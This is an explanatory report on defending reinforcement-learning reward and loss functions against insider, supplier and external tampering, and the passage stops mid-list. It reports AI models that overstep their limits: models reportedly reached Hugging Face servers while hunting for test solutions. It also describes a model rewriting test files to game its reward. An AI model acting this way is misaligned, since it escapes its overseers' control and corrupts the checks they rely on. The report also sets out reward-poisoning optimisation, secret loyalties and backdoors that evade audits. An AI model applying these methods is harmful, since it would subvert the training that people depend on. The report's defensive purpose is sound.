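# Protecting Reinforcement-Learning Reward and Loss Functions from Insider and External Tampering

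## What reward and loss functions are, and why they are protected

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number for what it did, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high number. Engineers use it to train robots and game-playing programs, and developers of language models use it to turn a program that predicts text into an assistant that follows instructions or writes working code. The number comes from a reward function, which may be a few lines of code, a rule or another model. The training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to lower a second quantity, the loss function, whose value depends partly on the rewards. Because the system's behaviour comes from this training and is not written by hand, anyone who can change either function can change the behaviour without touching the finished system, so organisations guard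 both.

### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot is in a corridor, with the door where it should drop a parcel three steps to its right and a charging dock one step to its left. The robot's policy is the learned rule it uses to choose actions. In each position, or state, the policy assigns a probability to each action, a step left or a step right. The reward function returns 10 for reaching the door, 2 for reaching the dock and 0 for any other step. The attempt ends when the robot reaches either the door or the dock. To keep the sums short, assume the robot never turns back once it has set off.

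Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast future rewards lose value. When γ is 0.9, setting off for the door is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and setting off for the dock is worth 2, so the best policy is to go to the door. When γ is 0.4, the door is worth only 1.6, so the best policy is to go and sit on the dock. Changing one digit in a settings file can therefore change the robot's best policy without changing the reward function.

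The rewards reach the parameters through the loss. In the simplest family of methods, called policy gradient, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ Gₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, sₜ for the state at step t, aₜ for the action the policy took there, π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) for the probability it gave to that action, and Gₜ for the return that followed. The sum runs over the N actions recorded in the latest batch of attempts. The minus sign is there because the algorithm lowers the loss while the purpose is to raise the return. Each update pushes up the probability of an action in proportion to its return.

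Most implementations first subtract a baseline, such as the average return, so that worse-than-average actions become rarer. If the robot has tried both directions equally often with γ at 0.9, the average return from the starting position is 5.05. The first step right then has a weight of +3.05 and the step left −3.05, so the policy shifts towards the door. If someone deletes the minus sign in the loss, every update makes the better action rarer instead. The reward code would again be unchanged, so a team that protected only that code would leave a fairly large gap in its defences.

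### The same machinery in language models

For a language model, the policy is the model itself. The state is the prompt and the text produced so far, and an action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of one). The model usually receives the reward once, when the answer is complete.

Some of these rewards come from graders. A grader is a program, a test suite or a judging model that scores an attempt at a task, for instance by running the code that the policy wrote or comparing its final answer with a known one. Where no such check exists, as with the tone or helpfulness of a reply, developers train a reward model. They collect preference data, which are records of which of two answers a judge preferred, and fit a neural network r by lowering

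−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred answer, y₂ the rejected one, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When the two scores are equal this loss is 0.69. When the preferred answer leads by 3 it falls to about 0.05. A reward model is thus itself the product of a loss function and a dataset, and swapping y₁ and y₂ in a record teaches it the reverse of what the judge meant.

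A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that training pushes hard against it tends to drift towards odd outputs that happen to score well. Developers commonly hold the policy back with a KL penalty. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The quantity to be raised becomes

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x; θ) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

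E is the average over prompts x and over answers y drawn from the policy, π₀ is a frozen reference model (usually the model from before this stage of training), and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become twenty times as likely as the reference to give some answer, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts about 0.3 from that answer's reward.

The policy that maximises J gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ). The reward and β enter this expression only as a ratio, so halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward. An inventory that included the reward model but not β would therefore omit one of the two terms in that ratio.

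### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually describe the protection of an asset in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read it. Integrity means that nobody has changed it without authorisation, and availability means that those entitled to use it can do so when they need to.

For a reward function, confidentiality covers things like hidden test cases, a judging model's written instructions, and a reward model's weights (its learned parameters). Integrity covers the function and everything that feeds it, including the discount factor and β. Availability covers whether the grader can respond. An offline grader may only stall the run, but training code sometimes substitutes a default score, such as 0, when a grader fails to answer in time. The outage then becomes an integrity problem, because the run continues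 on wrong rewards without anyone noticing.

The triad is coarse. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) splits it into nine capabilities that an adversary might gain over an asset: four degrees of reading, four of writing, and the ability to withhold it. Two of these apply especially well to rewards. "Contribute" is the ability to add data to an asset without being able to read the rest of it, which is roughly the position of a contract worker who submits preference records. "Indirectly inspect" is the ability to infer properties of an asset from its observable effects. A policy in training has something like this ability over its own reward function by design, because every score reveals a little about how the scoring works, so the reward function can't be kept completely confidential from the policy.

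### Why organisations treat them as internal assets

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, defines an asset in *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) as anything that has value to a person or organisation and so requires protection. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues distinguish assets that are valuable in themselves from assets that are valuable because they protect, or lead to, something else. A reward function belongs mostly to the second group. A rival might pay for a well-made grader, but its main value to an attacker is as a route to the model it trains.

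A reward function guides the model's training for the whole run. In one example from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, an adversary controls one of two sources of training data and cannot poison the other, trusted source. Tampering with a reward function can affect all of the training, because the same function scores every attempt. The policy also generates the attempts it learns from next, so an early distortion changes later training data.

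A small edit to the source code can have wide effects, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its consequences. Suppose somebody adds a bonus of 0.5 to every answer that recommends a certain product, with β at 0.1. Under the formula for the best policy, the odds of such an answer against an otherwise equal one rise by a factor of exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. Real training runs stop well short of that theoretical optimum, so this figure is not a forecast.

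An edit to the reward is hard to find once training is over. A bonus for a product is one legible line in the source code, but its effect is spread across the weights of the finished model. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that some models are so complex that they cannot easily be inspected thoroughly. It adds that ordinary engineering practice can track the code that defines a model, but that tracking is incomplete for the final weights, which exist only after training. Backdoors, which are trained-in behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present, are the hardest to find because ordinary testing may never supply the trigger. This is a reason to guard the reward while it is still readable, although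 a reward model is itself a set of weights and so is never readable in the way source code is.

The last reason to protect these functions is to keep their contents secret. A person who knows exactly what a grader checks can build a system that passes the checks and does little else, and a model that has seen the test cases can reproduce the expected answers without solving the problem. This is an argument for hiding the function from those it scores, but a much weaker one for hiding it from colleagues, because each additional competent reader might notice a planted line of code. Where secrecy and integrity conflict, integrity seems the better one to favour, because a leaked grader can be replaced, while a corrupted one may already have shaped a model that people rely on.

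### How official guidance classes them

NIST states most directly that reward models need protection. Booth and colleagues recommend including them in secure code storage, alongside AI models, weights, pipelines and any other elements "that need their confidentiality, integrity, and/or availability protected" (PS.1.1.R1). This recommendation is part of a high-priority task on restricting access to code. They also ask organisations to verify the integrity, provenance and security of any reward models they acquire from outside (PW.4.4.R1).

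These recommendations do not name loss functions or hand-written reward functions. The task still covers both, because it applies to source code and to configuration that developers keep as code, which would also include γ and β. The document is guidance for organisations to adapt to their own risks, and Booth and colleagues state that it is not a checklist.

ENISA's December 2020 survey sorts AI assets into six categories (data, models, actors, processes, environment and tools, artefacts) and lists neither reward functions nor loss functions. It includes loss functions by implication, because it lists hyper-parameters, the settings that people choose because training cannot learn them from the data. In describing how teams build a model, ENISA counts the function that computes the model's error among these settings. The survey mentions reward functions only in a one-sentence description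 of reinforcement learning. It predates the routine use of reward models in commercial language models, which may explain the omission. In a remark that applies directly here, ENISA writes that hard-to-detect changes to hyper-parameters "would make an ideal insider attack", meaning an attack by someone who misuses legitimate access.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues identify eight asset types: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, validation criteria, validation results and hyperparameters. Their appendix lists a "Training Reward function" as a component of hyperparameters, alongside the learning rate, rather than as a separate asset type. The loss function has no such entry, though validation results include loss values.

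A reward that is a formula with a few constants fits well under hyperparameters, but a reward model has its own parameters and training dataset, so it belongs to several of the eight types. The appendix also omits hyperparameters from the things that model parameters depend on. A team that copied the table would miss the path that matters here, from a changed reward to changed weights, although the main text does acknowledge that adversaries can attack the training process. Teams can start from these published lists, but they have to add the loss function, and often the reward function, themselves.

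### Tampering, mistakes and reward hacking

A reward can be bad through an honest mistake or through tampering. If the dock's reward in the corridor example rises from 2 to 9, the dock is worth more to the robot than the door, 9 against 8.1, and the robot stops delivering parcels. This is an honest mistake if an engineer raised the reward because robots kept running out of charge, misjudged the amount, and got a colleague's approval. If an insider instead raised it after the review, without approval, it is tampering, which is an unauthorised change to a reward function, a loss function or anything from which they are computed. It is also reward poisoning, the kind of tampering in which an attacker alters rewards or feedback during training so that the system learns a different policy.

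Both histories can produce identical weights, in which case examining the robot would not show which one occurred. A provenance record could, because it is a signed or otherwise protected account of which code, data and settings went into the result. ENISA faces the same difficulty when it sorts threats by cause, and it lists the compromise of a training algorithm under both malicious activity and unintentional damage.

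In reward hacking, the policy exploits a flaw in the reward that nobody planted, without changing the reward itself. For example, a coding model may learn to recognise a test suite's inputs and return the expected outputs without doing the computation. If the same model rewrites the test file so that every test passes, it has changed how its reward is computed, which is reward tampering by the model. Checking that the approved reward function is the one that ran would expose the rewritten file. It would not catch the memorised tests or the engineer's 9, because in both cases the approved function ran as approved.

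It makes more sense to count a deliberate flaw as tampering even if it passed code review. An insider can disguise the flaw as a mistake and submit it in the ordinary way, and a colleague may approve it. The change is then formally authorised, but the reviewer approved only what they believed the code did. If an organisation accepted that approval as authorisation, its definition of tampering would leave out attacks by its most capable insiders.

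## Listing what must be protected and who could change it

The simplest way to find everything that can change a reward is to follow one training update from start to finish. The pipeline draws a task from a task set, for example a request to write a function that sorts dates, with tests that the policy is not supposed to see. The policy makes several attempts, and a grader runs each one against the tests. A judging model may also score the attempts for clarity, following written instructions called a judge prompt, and a reward model may score them for tone. The pipeline then multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

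The training code then clips and normalises the rewards. Clipping limits them to a set range, so that one extreme score can't dominate the update. A common form of normalisation subtracts the average reward over the attempts at the same task, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of their spread. If one attempt in four passes, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 become about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58. The loss code turns these numbers into an update. It often includes a second kind of clipping, which limits how far one update can move the probability of an action. The KL penalty is applied either in the loss code or in the reward itself. Third-party libraries perform much of this computation. The run-time configuration, the settings someone supplies at launch, determines which version of each component the job loads.

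A team has to consider these parts together, because one can magnify another. Suppose all four attempts pass the tests, and a style score with a weight of 0.01 raises the reward of one of them. The rewards are 1.01, 1, 1 and 1. After normalisation they are again about 1.73 and three times −0.58, as if that attempt had passed and the others had failed. A reviewer who saw only the 0.01 weight would reasonably call it negligible. If the style score is also equal for all four, every normalised reward is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task, so a faulty grader that passes every attempt in effect removes its task from training.

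### The inventory

The table lists the parts roughly in the order they act. Its last column is written for a team that logs basic statistics of each run and keeps its own code under version control, a system that records every edit and its author.

| Part | Form | Who normally writes to it | How an unauthorised change could arrive | How visible it would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task sets and hidden tests | Data files, often with a small software environment for each task | Research engineers, outside suppliers, models that generate tasks | A supplier's delivery, or write access to the storage | Low: people read only a sample |
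| Grader code | Source code | Engineers, or suppliers whose tasks come with graders | A disguised flaw that passes review, or a file swap after review | Fairly high in the team's own repository, lower in a supplier's package |
| Judge prompts | Plain text | Researchers | An edit outside code review, because it is "only wording" | Easy to read, but the effect is hard to predict |
| Preference data | Records of choices between outputs | Annotators, users, judging models | False judgements, or an edit to stored records | Low: each record is legible, but there are too many |
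| Reward-model weights | A large file of numbers | The job that trains the reward model | A file swap, or false preference data upstream | Unreadable; a swap shows only against a trusted record of the original |
| Weights that combine rewards | A few numbers in a settings file | Researchers | A changed number | Easy to see and easy to mistake for tuning |
| Clipping and normalisation | A few lines of code and some limits | Engineers who maintain the training framework | An edit to the code or to a limit | Moderate: reward statistics in the logs may shift |
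| KL coefficient (β) | One number, or a schedule of numbers | Whoever designs the run | An override at launch | Moderate: the distance from the reference model may shift |
| Loss code | Source code | Engineers who maintain the training framework | An edit to the repository, or to the copy on the cluster | High for gross errors, low for subtle ones |
| Third-party libraries | Packages from public registries | Outside maintainers | A compromised release that installs automatically | Low: few teams read the code they import |
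| Run-time configuration | Launch commands, environment variables, addresses of grader services | Whoever starts the job, and scheduling software | A one-off override by anyone with launch rights | Low, unless the system records the final settings |

A team that protected only its own repository would cover its graders, normalisation and loss, and perhaps the judge prompts. Most of the other parts are in storage, in a public registry or in the command that starts the job. Run-time configuration is probably the easiest to overlook. A single setting can make the job use a different grader while the approved one remains unchanged in the repository.

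A change to a small part is easy to see but hard to judge. If someone lowers β from 0.1 to 0.05 maliciously, it looks like an experiment, because researchers change β all the time. In preference data, a careful reader might well recognise a false record, but no one reads every record when there are a million.

### Who could make a change

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of defending AI systems against secret or unauthorised modification, lists four threat actors: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents (systems with goals that their developers did not intend) and terrorist organisations. It rates nation-states as the most likely to attack and insiders as moderately likely. These categories sort actors mainly by motive and resources. An inventory also needs to sort them by access, because a foreign intelligence service that recruits an engineer gains that engineer's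 access.

Engineers have write access to most of the items in the table and know where monitoring is weak. ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with model training, which shows that the threat is real. Banerjee and Aarne add that junior staff who work directly on training can act less visibly within the organisation than executives can. The legal deterrent is also uncertain. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, US prosecutors have not yet tested the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately hold.

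An executive may never edit a file, but often has the authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need and may influence the review. A change to the reward that an executive wants can therefore receive every required approval. An organisation has to decide in advance which changes even its chief executive can't authorise alone, because otherwise it is hard to say which of the chief executive's changes would be unauthorised.

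Outside intruders usually start with stolen credentials, which give them the same access as the credentials' owner. Suppliers of tasks and graders can alter their products before delivery, where the buyer's access controls don't apply. Annotators write preference records directly, and users can do something similar wherever a developer trains on their ratings. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who, without access to internal systems, elicit undesirable answers from a model and then reward them with a "thumbs up". Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorist organisations to do little more than crudely poison public datasets, which would leave most of the assets in the table out of their reach.

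The model being trained is also an actor, because it produces the attempts that the grader scores and sometimes runs code near the grader. OpenAI reported that during a security evaluation in 2026, its models gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, while looking for the test's solutions. The models weren't trying to alter a reward, but the incident shows that a model can look for its grader's secrets well outside its assigned environment.

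### Breaches at suppliers in 2026

Mercor recruits experts such as doctors and lawyers to produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In April, the company confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). After its investigation, Mercor (2026) stated that the breach affected sensitive information belonging to a very limited subset of its nearly five million experts. According to Nolan, reports that the breach had also exposed customers' datasets were unconfirmed.

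According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), the breach began two suppliers up the chain, when a hacking group compromised the security scanner Trivy. LiteLLM's automated build process installed the compromised version, and the attackers' code then entered two LiteLLM releases. Those releases were available for only 40 minutes but could expose cloud keys and publishing credentials. The figure of 2,500 organisations is an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK, which reconstructed the exposure and calls for independent verification.

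*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces LiteLLM's second compromise, in October, to a master key that the project had accidentally published in May. The project removed the file but did not revoke the key, and an attacker later used it to gain control of all of LiteLLM's code repositories. Users downloaded the resulting malicious package about 49,000 times, according to the security firm Wiz.

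Also in October, intruders twice breached Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that in the second breach the intruders reached development machines, ran an unauthorised workload, and gained access to datasets and other AI-related data. Fireworks AI also offers a reinforcement learning service, so such a platform can hold reward code as well as finished models. Greig does not report that the intruders changed any of it.

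In July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) acknowledged unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI's models had carried out the intrusion. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

The confirmed harm in these cases is theft and exposure; no grader, label or reward is known to have been changed. The cases are fairly good evidence that outsiders can reach the places where these are kept, but weak evidence that outsiders want to alter them. Banerjee and Aarne similarly leave financially motivated criminals off their list of leading threats, because they judge that corrupting a model earns little compared with ransomware or data theft. But Greig reports that some groups now specialise in breaking in and hand over to others, who resell access to language models. Someone with a different purpose could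 buy that access, so defenders can infer less from the original criminals' motives.

### How much control each actor has

"Has access" is too vague for an inventory, since an annotator and a storage administrator both have access to preference data. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel distinguish nine more specific capabilities. An adversary with a reading capability may inspect a whole asset, inspect part of it, infer its properties indirectly, or only monitor whether and how often it is used. The strongest writing capability is making arbitrary changes. The next is making limited changes, either because the adversary can reach only part of the asset or because the edits must escape notice. An adversary may also influence an asset indirectly, usually through something it depends on, or contribute to it, as an annotator does, which means only adding to it.

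Some of these capabilities imply others. Anyone who can make arbitrary changes to an asset can also read all of it, and can withhold it by deleting it. A contributor gets only influence and indirect inspection, and only over their own data. A capability over one asset also tends to give a weaker capability over the assets that depend on it. Full control of one component usually gives weaker control of the whole, and control of a dataset gives only influence over the model trained on it.

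Annotators who contribute preference data can influence the reward model, and so can users whose ratings are used in training. A supplier who delivers a tenth of the records can change that tenth at will, and so can make limited changes to the dataset as a whole. An engineer with write access to the storage can make arbitrary changes. The training job normally needs only to read its datasets, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out, so a job that can also write to them probably has more permission than it needs.

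An engineer who can merge edits to the grader code without review can make arbitrary changes. If a colleague must approve each edit, the engineer can make only limited changes, because they have to look innocent. The policy can inspect the grader indirectly through the scores it receives, and might be able to make limited changes if its attempts run where the test files are writable.

If a Python grader imports a library, the library's maintainer can make almost arbitrary changes while the job runs, without changing the grader's source file, unless the team isolates the library. Most training code is written in Python, where an imported package ordinarily runs with the same permissions as the program that imports it and can replace the program's other functions in memory. A reward inventory should record this as an exception to the general rule that someone who controls one component has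 less than full control of the grader. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues leave room for such exceptions by saying that capabilities "typically" weaken.

When they analyse an attack rather than a vulnerability, they look for the weakest capability that would make it possible. Poisoning preference data requires only the ability to contribute, which annotators and some users have by design. Changing the grader's code requires at least the ability to make limited changes, which far fewer people should have.

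### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalties

Attackers with the same capability may have different goals. Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, and subversion, which makes it behave in ways that serve the attacker. Of the changes described earlier, deleting the minus sign from the loss is sabotage, and adding a bonus for recommending a product is subversion.

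They regard sabotage as relatively easy to detect, because performance monitoring and capability tests reveal it. This is convincing for the missing minus sign, which would ruin a run quickly, but less so for a grader that passes every attempt on a tenth of the tasks. Those tasks would stop contributing to the update, and the model might end up slightly weaker. With no untampered run for comparison, the team might attribute the difference to bad luck or poor data.

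Banerjee and Aarne describe three levels of subversion. A systematic political bias is the easiest to find, because it appears whenever someone asks about the subject often enough. Basic backdoors are harder to find and already technically feasible. The most serious level is the "sophisticated secret loyalty", in which a model schemes for an attacker on its own initiative, across many situations and without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the capabilities for this but may soon acquire them.

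*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses a wider definition, in which a secretly loyal model is one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The definition doesn't require scheming, so it covers cases that exist now. The paper reports that researchers can already train such loyalties into openly available models in ways that evade black-box auditing, which examines a model only through its inputs and outputs. It also cites a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this behaviour does not by itself establish that anyone intended it.

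The apparent disagreement over whether secret loyalties are possible today therefore comes largely from different definitions. The wider definition is more useful for reward protection, because a judge prompt that quietly favours one person's interests needs guarding against whether or not the resulting model can scheme. Under that definition the executive is also more worrying, because the person able to override the review may also be the principal.

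### Is training data the main route?

Banerjee and Aarne conclude that the main routes for both sabotage and subversion are poisoned pre-training data, the text a model first learns from, and poisoned post-training data, which includes the records used for later reinforcement learning. They give other routes lower priority because those are relatively easy to detect.

Their case for pre-training data is partly that an outsider can place malicious text on the public internet and hope that a developer collects it. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. However, the attacker can't be sure the text will survive filtering or have the intended effect. Tampering with post-training data mostly requires an insider, but that insider can study the filters first. Both kinds of tampering are difficult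 to detect. In one attack on post-training data that they describe, a language model acting as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

This judgement already covers part of the reward inventory. Preference data is post-training data, so an attacker who poisons it is tampering with the reward through the route that Banerjee and Aarne rank first. Swapping the reward model resembles another attack they single out for concern, replacing a model's weights with a poisoned version. Their ranking hardly addresses grader code, reward weights, normalisation, β, the loss or the run-time configuration. The nearest category is attacks that introduce bugs into the training infrastructure. They call these attacks quite plausible, but mention them as a way to slow AI development and place them outside the study's scope.

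Their detection argument does not apply to these parts. Their examples are direct edits to a model's weights. Setting weights to zero leaves a visible pattern, and adding random noise causes a sudden rise in the loss compared with earlier checkpoints, the saved copies of a model. A changed reward leaves neither sign, because ordinary training updates carry its effect into the weights gradually, with no data filter between the reward and the update. The logged reward may also rise as expected, because the altered function produces the log.

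There are still good reasons to rank reward code lower. A grader may be a few hundred lines long, so a competent reader can go through all of it, but nobody can read trillions of tokens of text. Version control also attaches a name to each edit. A reward can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already produces at least occasionally, because the update works on the policy's own attempts, whereas training examples can demonstrate behaviour it has never shown. To plant a rare conditional behaviour, an attacker would probably need some control over the task set as well as the reward.

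These advantages depend on somebody reading the code and on the job running the version they read. Banerjee and Aarne seem to accept the underlying point when they warn that an attacker might swap a data-filtering algorithm for a worse one or interfere with its development. A grader, like a filter, is a fairly small program that determines what a model learns from, so it would be odd to protect only one of them.

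Their ranking rests on reasoning rather than counts of past attacks. It is convincing for outsiders with no internal access, who can reach data more easily than anything else in the table. It is much less convincing for insiders, because an engineer who can edit post-training data can often edit the launch settings too, and a change to the settings is smaller and more certain to take effect. A team worried about insiders should give reward code and configuration at least the same priority as data, particularly as there are far fewer files to guard.

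## Estimating what a changed reward does to the policy

A team that knows who could change the reward also needs to know how much a given change would matter. Suppose a language model can give two answers to a question about combining medicines. Answer A is detailed but omits the warnings, so a grader gives it 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. Answer B is less detailed but includes the warnings, and scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety. The reward is a weighted sum of the two scores.

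### Two answers and one weight

With both weights at 1, B earns 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 and A earns 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. If someone changes the safety weight to w, the rewards become

r_A = 0.9 + 0.2w and r_B = 0.6 + 0.9w

They are equal when 0.7w = 0.3, so the order reverses once w falls below about 0.43.

Without a KL penalty, the best policy would switch abruptly at that point from always choosing B to always choosing A. The penalty makes the switch gradual, because the best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). Let p be the probability that the trained policy chooses B, and q the probability that the reference model does. Dividing B's probability by A's and taking logarithms gives

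log( p/(1 − p) ) = log( q/(1 − q) ) + (r_B − r_A)/β

The odds of B are therefore the starting odds multiplied by exp((r_B − r_A)/β). With equal starting odds and β at 0.1, the sums are:

| Safety weight | r_A | r_B | (r_B − r_A)/β | Odds of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 4.0 | 54.6 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 1.06 | 1.32 | 2.6 | 13.5 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
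| 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.2 | 0.82 | 45% |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −3.0 | 0.05 | 5% |

The effect is far from proportional to the edit. Lowering the weight to 0.8 reduces B's share by only five percentage points, but lowering it further to 0.5 reduces the share by another 31. Someone who tested only 0.8 might wrongly conclude that the weight hardly matters.

The starting odds also matter. If the reference model already prefers B by 20 to 1, removing the safety score makes the two answers roughly equally likely, because 20 × 0.05 is about 1. A larger β also offers some protection, but the stronger penalty weakens the effect of the intended reward as well as the tampered one. With β at 0.5, the policy still chooses B 35% of the time when the safety weight is 0, but only 69% of the time when the weight is 1.

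The same calculation extends to a whole model. A team can draw a few thousand answers from the reference model, score each one under both the approved and the changed reward, and give it a weight of exp(r/β) for each score. The unsafe answers' share of the total weight under each reward then estimates how often a policy fully trained on that reward would give them. The estimate is rough because real runs stop before the optimum and answers missing from the sample get no weight. When β is small, a few high-scoring answers can also hold nearly all the weight, so the result depends on which answers happened to be drawn.

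### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

An attacker would probably do this calculation in reverse, starting from the behaviour they want and looking for a reward that produces it. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, write the task as

minimise ‖R − R̄‖ₚ

subject to ρ(π†, R) ≥ ρ(π, R) + ε for every policy π other than π†

R̄ is the original reward function, written as a list with one number for each state-action pair, and R is the poisoned version. The bars denote the distance between the two lists. When p is 1, the distance is the sum of all the changes, and when p is infinite, it is the largest single change. π† is the target policy, which the attacker wants the system to learn, and ρ(π, R) is the long-run average reward per step that a policy π earns under R. The margin ε is the amount by which the target's average reward must exceed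 that of every other policy. If the margin were zero, another policy could tie with the target, and the learner could settle on either one.

In the two-answer example, let the target policy be "always choose A". B leads by 0.4, so the attacker has to shift the difference by 0.4 + ε. With ε at 0.1 and p at 1, the smallest attack has size 0.5, whether the attacker raises A, lowers B or does some of each. With p infinite, the smallest attack raises A by 0.25 and lowers B by 0.25, so its size is 0.25. Under the KL formula, with β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the policy chooses A 73% of the time when the margin ε is 0.1 and 98% of the time when it is 0.4.

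Rakhsha and colleagues include the distance in the problem because they assume the attacker wants to avoid detection. It is a reasonable measure of how noticeable a change is to someone watching reward statistics, but a poor one for a code reviewer. For example, changing the safety weight from 1 to 0.2 alters the reward of almost every answer in the training run, but the edit changes only one number.

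### When an attacker can teach any policy

Checking the target policy against every other policy quickly becomes impossible as the number of states grows. With 100 states and two actions in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state, and here there are only 100 of those. Standard software can then solve the problem, and took less than a second on a version with 100 states.

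Their main theorem establishes that a solution always exists, whatever the target policy, and puts limits on its cost. For a neighbour that takes action a in state s, let

χ(s, a) = max{ 0, (ρ_neighbour − ρ_target + ε) / μ(s) }

where both averages use the original reward and μ(s) is the share of its time that the neighbour spends in state s. This is the penalty that would make the deviation unattractive if the attacker changed nothing else. The cheapest attack then costs

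(α/2) max χ ≤ ‖R − R̄‖ₚ ≤ ‖χ‖ₚ

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the smallest overlap between the next states that any two choices can lead to. In the two-answer example there is only one state, so α and μ are both 1. With ε at 0.1, χ is 0.5 and the limits are 0.25 and 0.5, which equal the two values found above.

The division by μ(s) can make the required penalty large in rarely visited states. A deviation in a state visited 1% of the time barely affects the average reward, so enforcing a margin of 0.1 there requires a penalty of about 10. An attacker who wants rare misbehaviour may therefore need large changes in a few places, which a scan for extreme rewards is most likely to find.

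The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the original rewards and the environment's rules, and can change each reward separately and by any amount. It also assumes that every policy keeps returning to every state. An engineer with access to the repository would often know the rewards and rules. Rakhsha and colleagues also considered an attacker who changes how the environment responds to actions instead of changing the rewards. In their four-state simulation, that attack became impossible for margins above 0.85, whereas the attack on rewards was always possible. This comparison supports guarding the reward especially closely.

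If an attacker alters rewards while a system is learning, and penalises only actions outside the target policy, the learner takes those actions less and less often. The average change to the reward per step therefore approaches zero. Simulations with four states and two actions, averaged over 20 runs, showed this pattern. A monitor that sampled rewards only late in training could find almost nothing wrong, so records from the start of a run are worth keeping. An edit to the reward code, however, remains in the file even when it no longer affects many rewards.

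Real reward functions rarely allow a separate change for each state and action. Suppose the attacker can alter only the two weights and wants the model to give a third answer, C, that scores 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.55 for safety. These scores are exactly halfway between those of A and B, so under any weights C earns the average of their rewards. C can therefore tie with A and B but never beat both, so the attacker can't train the model to prefer C without more access, such as the ability to edit the grader.

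Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, turn this kind of limit into an exact test for environments where the reward and the chance of reaching each next state are linear functions of a shared list of features. The test computes the largest margin by which the target policy's actions can beat all others while the target's own rewards stay unchanged and the new reward parameters stay within a fixed size. If that margin is positive, the attacker can succeed at a total cost that grows more slowly than the length of training. If it is zero or negative, the cost of forcing the target policy on at least one standard learner grows in proportion to the length of training, even though that learner has no special defences. This result doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because the attacker here cannot set each reward independently. Aguilar Escamilla and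 colleagues warn that a result for a linear approximation may not hold for the real environment, so a team should not treat a favourable result as proof of safety.

### When an attack must fail

Attackers may also face a limit on the size of each change, for example because the training code clips extreme rewards. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how this limit affects attacks on Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated return for each state and action. The correct entry, Q*(s, a), is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

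Suppose the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ. Their combined effect on any return is at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which equals Δ/(1 − γ). The estimates therefore end up within that distance of the correct values, and the attacker can't permanently reverse two actions that differ by more than twice as much. Three thresholds follow:

- Below Δ₁ = (1 − γ)/2 × (the smallest gap, in any state, between the best action and the next best), the learner eventually finds the correct policy despite the attack.
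- Below Δ₂ = (1 − γ)/2 × (the largest gap, in any state, between the best action and the one the attacker wants), the attacker can't make the whole target policy stick, though the learner may not find the correct one either.
- Above Δ₃ = (1 + γ)/2 × (that same largest gap), an attack exists that succeeds.

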